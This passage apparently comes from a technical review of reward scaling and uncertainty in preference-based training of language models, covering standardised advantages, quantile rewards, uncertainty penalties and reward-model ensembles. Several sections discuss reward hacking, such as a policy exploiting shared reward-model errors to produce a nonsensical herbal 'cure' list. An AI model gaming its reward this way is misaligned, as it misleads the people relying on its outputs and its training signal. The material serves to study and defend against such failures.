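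Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation s is the same as using a separate β for each prompt, equal to η times s. Prompts with a wide spread of scores then no longer dominate training. If the scores are normally distributed, then by the earlier formula every prompt's target is 1/(2η²) nats from the starting policy, or half a nat at η = 1, whether the raw scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 5.

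Kaddour tested five temperatures on a small task in which a model had to output a ten-symbol sequence correctly. The model reached 1% error after 72, 67, 96, 141 and 260 steps at η = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Only the highest setting was much slower. Training tolerated this range partly because each round uses the latest policy as its reference, so η affects how far the policy moves in a round, not where it ends up. The scores were also exact, so there was no risk in following them too closely.

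Removing the anchor p_i from the target did far more harm. When the task rewarded only fully correct sequences, TPO ended with 7.4% error at a length of ten, while TPO without the anchor ended with more than 99%. This is probably because fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct sequence at first. In the other groups, every score is zero, and TPO sets the standardised scores to zero too. With the anchor, the target then equals the current policy, so nothing changes. Without it, the target is uniform, so nearly all updates push the eight attempts towards equal probability.

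Kaddour also trained two language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. TPO and GRPO both reached about 85% to 87% on school mathematics, and TPO did better on logic puzzles. Rules computed the rewards in all these tasks, so the experiments do not show how TPO performs with a faulty reward model.

### Near-ties become clear preferences

Suppose four responses are equally good, but noise in the reward model gives them scores of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. Standardising turns these scores into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same values it gives for scores of 0, 2, −2 and 0. At η = 1, the target for either set multiplies the odds between the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses by e^2.83, or about 17. With raw scores and β = 1, the factor would be 1.02 for the first set and 55 for the second.

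Seventeen is also the most that any four scores can produce. The squares of K standardised scores add up to K, so no two of them can differ by more than √(2K). This limits the effect of an absurdly high score, but the limit rises from 17 for four responses to 55 for eight and about 290 for sixteen. A near-tie can reach it as easily as a real difference. TPO changes nothing if all four scores are exactly equal, but a difference of 0.01 points can move the target from no preference to the strongest one possible.

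Kaddour acknowledges the problem and gives the example of one response scoring 0.001 while the rest score 0. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes it more generally by writing each score as a true value plus noise. When the noise varies more than the true values do, dividing by the total spread magnifies it to the size of a real preference. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts with very different spreads of true value:

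| Prompt | Spread of true values | KL with raw scores, β = 1 | KL after standardising, η = 1 | Share of KL due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 2 | 2.0 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.2% |
| Greeting | 0.05 | 0.006 nats | 0.5 nats | 80% |

Standardising moves the policy less on the problem, where the scores are informative, and about 80 times further on the greeting, where they are mostly noise. If the noise changes each time responses are scored, different responses score highest each time and the updates partly cancel, but these updates still make training less stable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A fixed error does more harm. If a reward model adds 0.01 points for each extra paragraph, the bonus hardly matters on the raw scale, but after standardising it determines which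 answers are favoured on a prompt where they are otherwise equal. This happens on more prompts as the policy improves and its responses become uniformly good.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores from a reward model, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. This makes sense because scores of 0 and 1 can't produce a near-tie. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in groups of eight such scores, the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51, excluding groups whose scores are all the same.

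The same paper trained models to recommend items and tried rewarding them by the share of people who had named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person in 40 named and the other lists score zero, standardising gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper calls this a worst case, because a different model trained normally with the same scaling and a control on length.

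### When the size of a gap carries the information

Forecasting shows what standardising loses even when the scores contain no errors. Suppose a model forecasts an event whose true chance is 70%, and its reward is the Brier score, computed as the negative squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). On average, this reward is highest for a forecast of 70%. Near that forecast, raising it slightly gains a little reward if the event happens and loses more if it doesn't. Because the event happens more often than not, these effects balance at exactly 70%.

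All forecasts in a group share one outcome, so standardising their scores removes the difference between the small gain and the large loss. A higher forecast then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it does not. Since the event happens 70% of the time, training keeps pushing the forecast up towards 100%.

*AlphaBet* (2026) reports this effect in practice for GLM-4.5-Air, which was trained on forecasting questions with either the Brier score or a logarithmic score. Standardised rewards made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, including the one not used in training. How often the model's top choice was right hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

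Leaving out the division can also fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Models trained with ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, and those trained without the division never did. Standardising each reward separately produced the correct format 81% of the time. When a developer adds several rewards together, their relative scales determine which ones the model learns from, so some form of scaling is hard to avoid.

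One compromise is to divide by the spread over a whole batch of prompts. This corrects a global scale error but keeps the differences in spread between prompts, including any caused by faults in the reward model. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that training with the fractional reward kept improving under this scaling. Another option is to add a minimum to the divisor. Adding 0.1 in the example with four near-equal scores reduces the factor from 17 to about 1.2. But the developer has to know the size of the noise in raw points to choose that minimum, which brings back some of the dependence on scale.

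### Outliers and the median

A single extreme score causes the opposite problem. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, training on standardised scores multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by about 12. If a fourth response wrongly scores 100, the standard deviation grows so much that this factor falls to 1.05 for the responses scoring 2 and 0. The odds of the outlier over each of the others rise only about tenfold, but the policy learns almost nothing about how the other three compare. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that the contrast among the other responses shrinks to zero as the outlier grows.

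*MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the median instead of the mean and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. In the example, the scores become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 98.5, which preserves the contrast among the first three. However, an exponential target like TPO's would then give the outlier almost all the probability unless the developer also capped the scores. GRPO is less sensitive to the outlier because its updates depend linearly on the scores. *AGPO* (2026) tried replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation or the interquartile range, and found both slightly more stable when rewards were binary or heavy-tailed and similar otherwise.

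Scaling with the median does not help with near-ties. The scores 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 have a median absolute deviation of 0.005, so scaling turns them into 0, 2, −2 and 0. The factor between best and worst then rises from 17 to 55.

### A hidden change in the KL penalty

Standardising rescales the reward but not the KL penalty, so it also changes the effect of the coefficient β. Lamparth and colleagues show that dividing rewards by their standard deviation in each training batch makes the effective KL coefficient equal to β times that standard deviation. This coefficient changes during training because the standard deviation is computed from the current policy's responses. If the policy settles on responses with similar scores, the penalty weakens relative to the original reward even though β stays the same.

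Standardising scores can confuse tests of whether a correction has removed a bias. In the earlier example, a correction for length removes 36% of the variance of the scores, so their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8. Standardising the corrected scores divides them by 0.8, which strengthens every remaining influence on the reward by 25% and keeps the policy moving as far from the reference model as before. If the reward model also favours flattery, the policy becomes more flattering even if flattery and length are unrelated. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that removing the length bias redirected the policy towards flattery specifically.

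Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and three strengths of length penalty. From no penalty to the strongest, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. But a penalty also alters the spread of the rewards, and because GRPO usually divides by that spread, the effective temperature would change too. Some of the difference between runs could therefore come from scale. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the rewards during training alongside the measured bias.

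### Replacing scores with quantiles

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, uses only a response's rank among the reference model's own responses. The method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, sample responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Replace the score of each training response with its quantile q, the share of those reference responses that score no higher.
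3. Compute Z. If the scores are continuous, the reference model's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the integral of exp(t/β) from 0 to 1, which equals β(exp(1/β) − 1).
4. Train the policy to minimise (q − β log Z − β log(π/π_ref))².

Knowing Z lets QRPO learn from single responses, whereas DPO and REBEL need pairs to cancel it. Sampling cannot supply Z for raw scores. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, the responses that contribute most to Z score about ten standard deviations above the mean, and the reference model produces a score that high only about once in 10²³ responses. The relative standard error of an estimate from n samples is √((e^100 − 1)/n), so n would have to be around e^100 just to bring it down to 1. Matrenok and colleagues round this to 10⁴⁰, although it is closer to 10⁴³. By contrast, the standard error of an estimated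 quantile is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 with twenty samples.

Quantiles also limit how far a wrong score can raise a response. Since q cannot exceed 1,

π∗/π_ref = exp(q/β)/Z ≤ exp(1/β) / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)) = (1/β) / (1 − exp(−1/β)),

which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. At β = 0.1, the target can give a response at most ten times its reference probability, however wrong its score. A faulty text that the reference model writes once in a million times can rise to once in 100,000. With raw scores, an error of a single point could multiply its weight by 22,000.

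| β | Quantile above which a response gains probability | Largest increase in probability | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 10 times | 1.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 100 times | 3.6 nats |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | 3,300 times | 7.1 nats |

The last row matters because Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where the limit protects much less. They warn that values this low reduce the probability of most training responses, so training depends on the model generalising towards better ones. In their runs, models trained this way improved quickly at first, then deteriorated sharply. They suggest using a larger β over several rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference. The limit then applies to each round separately, so two rounds at β = 0.1 can raise a response's probability a hundredfold.

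The limit applies only to increases. At β = 0.1, a response in the lowest quantile can fall to less than a two-thousandth of its reference probability, so a scoring error can still make a good response very unlikely. QRPO also treats near-ties as real differences. If the reference responses to a prompt scored 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, their quantiles would be 0.75, 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and at β = 0.1 the target would multiply the odds of the best response relative to the worst by about 1,800. At the top of the range, quantiles hide real differences, because any response that beats all the reference responses gets a quantile of 1, however large its lead.

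A developer can change the distribution of the rewards by applying another function to the quantile. For instance, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function makes the rewards normally distributed, with a known Z of exp(1/(2β²)). But these rewards have no upper limit, so the 1/β bound no longer holds.

### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, covering two base models, two data sets and a range of settings. They used the same reward model to produce the scores for QRPO and REBEL and the labels for DPO and SimPO. They chose the best model for each method on separate validation data. The first four rows of the table show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row shows the share of test cases passed on programming problems.

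| Model and data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 32.7% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row, although its lead over SimPO was small except on the programming problems. Matrenok and colleagues used an ordinary reward model and did not add noise or bias to its scores, so the results do not show whether the 1/β limit helps when scores are wrong.

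The tested models also used very rough quantile estimates. The best QRPO models used three reference scores per prompt on UltraFeedback and only one on Magpie-Air, where every quantile was therefore 0 or 1. One score was enough on Magpie-Air because a stronger model had written the training responses, which mostly beat the reference model's. When the training responses came from the reference model, performance rose steadily with the number of reference scores. With only one score, about half of such responses get a quantile of 1, and at β = 0.1 the loss sets a target of ten times the reference probability for all of them, which no policy can reach.

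To measure length bias, Matrenok and colleagues compared the lengths of each trained model's responses with the responses' implicit rewards. Longer responses had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under REBEL and QRPO. SimPO's responses were shorter overall, but its length bias was as strong as DPO's. REBEL uses raw score gaps, so quantiles weren't needed to avoid the bias. The reward model's developers had trained it to counteract length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting its scores to labels loses this correction. That can't fully explain the result, because the QRPO model in this comparison used quantiles of 0 and 1, which also discard the sizes of the gaps. If a reward model favours long answers, training on its scores would presumably pass that bias on to the trained model.

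### A scale for each preference pair

An earlier method learns the scale from the preference labels. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give each pair its own scaling factor τ and minimise

−τ log σ(d/τ) + ρτ,

where d is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response and ρ is a constant. During training, an inner optimisation finds the best τ for each pair, between a lower and an upper limit. If people prefer one response with probability p, the best gap is τ log(p/(1 − p)), with τ at its upper limit for clear preferences and at its lower limit for doubtful ones.

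The method deliberately departs from calibration. With limits of 0.1 and 5, and ρ set so that the switch falls between 60% and 80% agreement, a 60% preference would get a gap of 0.04 instead of its log-odds of 0.41, and an 80% preference would get 6.9 instead of 1.4. The method therefore suits a developer who wants clear preferences to count for more than their log-odds, but it doesn't correct a reward model's scale.

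It does not protect against flipped labels either. The best τ depends on the size of d and not on its sign, so a pair that the model confidently ranks gets a large τ whether or not the ranking matches the label. Between its limits, τ grows in proportion to the size of d, so the push towards a label that contradicts the model's ranking stays constant instead of fading. Hong and colleagues derive the loss from a robust-optimisation formula, but they write that their aim is better reward learning, which they distinguish from distributional robustness.

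In Hong and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, the learnt factors followed the strength of preferences, and were larger on average for pairs that annotators had marked as clearer. Adding the method to DPO raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on summaries and dialogues. A variant with a quadratic penalty on τ won 56.0% on dialogues, against 53.4% for DPO. In three simulated robot tasks, where the true reward supplied the labels, the method raised the best return by between 6% and 28%. The gains were larger on all three tasks, between 9% and 52%, when they selected reward models by accuracy on preference pairs, as a developer without the true reward would have to do.

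## Allowing for uncertainty in the scores

Standardising scores or converting them to ranks treats every score as equally reliable. But a reward model's scores are more reliable for some kinds of response than for others, because its training data cover some kinds thoroughly and others hardly at all. Several methods estimate how unreliable each score is and give the less reliable ones less weight. Most use disagreement between reward models as the estimate.

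### Subtracting an allowance for error

Suppose each score r(x, y) may be wrong by up to κ(x, y) in either direction. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, look for the policy with the best penalised reward under the worst scores that these limits allow. For any policy, the worst case is that every response is overrated by its full allowance. So r − κ replaces r in the usual objective, and the target is proportional to

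π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − κ(x, y))/β).

The table shows the first two-response example (reference probabilities of 80% and 20%, scores of 0 and 2, β = 1) with allowances for error added.

| Allowance for A | Allowance for B | Gap after subtraction | Target probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 87% |

Only the difference between the two responses' allowances for uncertainty matters, because an equal allowance for both cancels like any per-prompt offset. A larger allowance for A than for B makes B more likely than it was under the original scores.

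An allowance of 1 for both responses changes nothing because the worst case lowers both scores together, which preserves B's lead of 2 points. But that lead could be entirely an error if B is overrated and A is underrated. This is the worst case for a developer who cares about the improvement over the reference model. The gap then shrinks by the sum of the two allowances, so with an allowance of 1 for each response, the cautious policy stays at the reference.

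Ahmed and colleagues calculate κ from the number of comparisons that link each response to the others. If A and B are compared with each other 100 times and C is compared only once, with B, the allowance for C is about twice that for A or B. But most preference data have only two responses per prompt, so the formula gives both responses the same allowance and the penalty disappears, even if the pair has only one label.

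In a small grid world with unevenly distributed comparisons, the method earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated safety constraints 73% less often. The language-model test used a related reweighting on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%, and the average gap in log-probability widened slightly, although a more cautious method should narrow it.

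### Penalties inside the DPO loss

An earlier method put the same subtraction into DPO. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, start from r − u, where u is the standard deviation of a response's scores across several reward models. The loss becomes

−log σ(Δ + u_w − u_l),

where Δ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the chosen response, and u_w and u_l are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses. More doubt about the chosen response weakens the update, and more doubt about the rejected one strengthens it. If the labels on a pair never conflict, however, the best margin is still infinite, so the penalty only changes how fast training approaches it.

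Houliston and colleagues wanted uncertainty to matter even when it is equal for both responses, so their main method multiplies each score by exp(−u/τ), where u is the score's uncertainty and τ is a constant. If this factor is ½ for both responses, the gap between their scores halves, which has the same effect as doubling β. But multiplication makes the result depend on where zero lies on the score scale. The same factor raises a score of −2 to −1, so uncertainty about a bad response can improve its score. The derivation also treats log Z(x) as negligible, because it no longer cancels when the two uncertainties differ. If scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, β log Z(x) is 5 points at β = 0.1, or five standard deviations.

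The multiplied loss can also strengthen updates on mislabelled pairs, which it was meant to weaken. It multiplies the implicit rewards by exp(u/τ). If that factor is 2 for both responses and the policy disagrees with the label by 1 point, the push towards the label is 1.76, compared with 0.73 under plain DPO. The push becomes weaker than DPO's only once the policy agrees with the label by a large enough margin.

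The experiment was small even for 2024. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, and the uncertainties came from five GPT-2 reward models that together ranked 67% of test pairs correctly. On 500 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, the average score was −0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best additive version and 0.099 for the best multiplicative one, each with a standard error of about 0.011. The same reward models also produced these scores, so the evaluation would not have revealed an error they shared.

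### A family of reward models

Reward distillation fits the policy's implicit reward gaps between responses to the gaps in their scores. Fisch and colleagues extended it to several reward models. Their pessimistic objective maximises the policy's improvement over the reference model, minus the KL penalty, under the reward model in the family least favourable to that policy. Because the objective measures improvement, uncertainty about either response's reward discourages moving probability from one to the other.

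According to their theorem, the solution is whichever reward model's target is closest to the reference, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π). The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which requires the family to contain every weighted average of its members, and a finite list of reward models does not. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, one reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, and another scores B 1 point higher than A. At β = 1, the closest target is the second model's, which gives B a probability of 73%. Under the first reward model, that policy is worse than the reference. The cautious policy is instead the reference itself, which is the target for a weighted average of the two reward models.

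For each batch, the practical loss takes the distillation error for the reward model that the policy currently fits best and adds γ KL(π_ref ‖ π). The KL term makes the loss conservative, since without it the policy could follow whichever scores are easiest to match. Even with a single reward model, the term protects against other reward models with similar score gaps. Fisch and colleagues also add it to plain DPO, where it can keep the margin finite.

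They tested these losses on summaries of Reddit posts with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth and used them to relabel all the pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Every label agreed with the reward model's scores, so the bias came from the choice of pairs. The reward model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs whose lengths clearly differed, so the sets favouring short summaries were the hardest.

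For the ensemble, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. The results depended on the direction of the bias:

- When longer summaries won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best.
- When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from one reward model did best.
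- Adding the KL term to DPO without distillation brought no benefit over the distillation methods.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, plain distillation beat it in 65.6%, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, plain distillation and DPO each won 48.2%.

The ensemble helped when the researchers trained its reward models on data that favoured different summary lengths. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on data favouring long ones. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. A developer therefore needs to suspect a particular bias before training an ensemble to counter it.

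### Choosing the weight on a score

Another approach estimates how much to trust a reward model as a whole. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues use a target proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^α exp(w · r(x, y)).

The exponent α "tempers" the reference model, making it sharper or flatter, and w "tilts" it towards the scores. Setting α = 1 and w = 1/β gives the usual target. Wang and colleagues fit both parameters to a small set of questions with known answers. Their method works on responses sampled from the reference model and does not train the policy.

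The weight w can be zero or negative because a score can be uninformative or reliably wrong. Suppose a question has two answers, and the reward model scores one 1 and the other 0. If the higher-scored answer is right with probability q, independently of the reference model, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that answer by q/(1 − q). The right weight is therefore log(q/(1 − q)). This is 1.39 for a reward model that is right 80% of the time, 0 at 50% and −1.39 at 20%, and a positive β can't represent the last two values.

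Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. The language model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most likely answer. When w was restricted to zero or above, the combination's accuracy fell towards these levels as the reward model's accuracy approached 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing. When negative weights were allowed, the combination's accuracy rose again as the reward model's fell below 40%, because the answers that a bad enough reward model scores highly are the ones to avoid.

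The artificial errors occurred at random and at a fixed rate. A single weight can't correct a reward model that is right about ordinary responses but wrong about a rare exploit. In Gans's example, a large positive weight favours the exploit, and a negative weight favours ordinary responses over good ones.

The same method can pool several models. With fitted weights on four small language models, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 44% to 60% when the weakest model wrote the candidate answers, and from 82% to 84% when the strongest did. But correlated errors limit the gain from pooling. For a question with two answers, suppose each model's log-odds for the right answer are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One model is right 84% of the time, and nine independent models pooled together are right 99.9% of the time. If the correlation between models is 0.5, nine models are right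 only 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

### Errors that reward models share

One of Houliston and colleagues' test prompts asked which herbs can cure cancer. The data set's preferred answer, which advised against using herbs, had an average score of 0.65 across the five reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A policy trained with the additive penalty gave a nonsensical list of remedies that included a lampshade, and this answer averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Subtracting the standard deviations would reduce the nonsensical answer's lead of 2.48 points by only 0.02. The five reward models, which had the same architecture and nearly the same training data, all scored that answer too high.

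Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can rule out errors shared by all the judges. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring it 3 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

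They also show how much averaging can help. If each judge's error is c + u_j, where all judges share c and the u_j are independent, the average error of J judges has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding judges reduces only the second term, and disagreement between judges measures only Var(u). If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, averaging J judges reduces variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and its noise looks like an error shared by the whole panel. They also cite a study by Kohli in which nine judges were equivalent to about two.

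In another test, a panel of five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer slightly more often than single judges did, and it overstated the quality of its choices much less. But penalising disagreement between the judges was not clearly better than averaging their scores. It led to correct choices on 10.8% of problems, compared with 10.0% for averaging. A DPO trial with three training runs per method was too small to show whether selecting data by disagreement helps.

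Using models from different developers only partly solves the problem of shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

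How often two models make the same error depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. They would both accept 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26. These models judged fixed factual claims, so the percentages may not carry over to reward scores, where training also searches for responses that exploit the errors.

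Disagreement can still help detect some errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that simulate users and found that they shared 58% of their error variance. Disagreement still separated valid from invalid estimates of differences well, with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it worked less well for estimates of levels. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancels in comparisons between countries. Per-prompt offsets cancel from score gaps in the same way, but a shared bias toward long answers does not.

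For the same reason, the spread of individual scores can exaggerate the uncertainty that matters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) therefore measured the variance of both scores and score gaps when it compared ten reward models trained on the same data.

### Disagreement that is not error

Reward models in an ensemble can also disagree because people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of up to eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matched the share of annotators who did. If 70% of people prefer one response, a single model that always ranks it higher has a squared error of 0.09, while an ensemble can be split in a proportion closer to 70%. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model of that kind. A penalty on the spread of the ensemble's scores would discourage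 responses that some people like and others dislike, even if the ensemble represents both groups correctly.

Dropping disputed cases has a similar drawback. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains policies on rewards from several language-model judges, warns that its filter could discard a case where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss. It also notes that combining judges reduces their individual biases but leaves the ones they share.

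### Calibrating the uncertainty

Estimates of uncertainty need testing too. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of attaching upper and lower bounds to reward scores. It converts them into bounds on the probability that people prefer one response, and counts an error when the observed share of preferences falls outside them. Very wide bounds would always pass this test, so it also measures how often a reward model is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong. The reward model's size and starting checkpoint mattered most, and the paper concludes that most earlier work could have made better choices, especially by starting from models already tuned for reward modelling. But because the test compares the bounds with preference labels, a reward model biased towards long answers can pass if the labels share that bias.

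Tasks with checkable answers allow a more independent test. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates reward models that score partial solutions to mathematics problems. A language model writes eight continuations of each partial solution, and the share that reach the correct answer is an estimate of the probability of success. This estimate can expose an error that every reward model shares, but with eight continuations it has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points.

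Such checks can require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used the correct answers to mathematics problems as outside evidence to derive a limit on how far a panel's errors could distort the choice of an answer. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.
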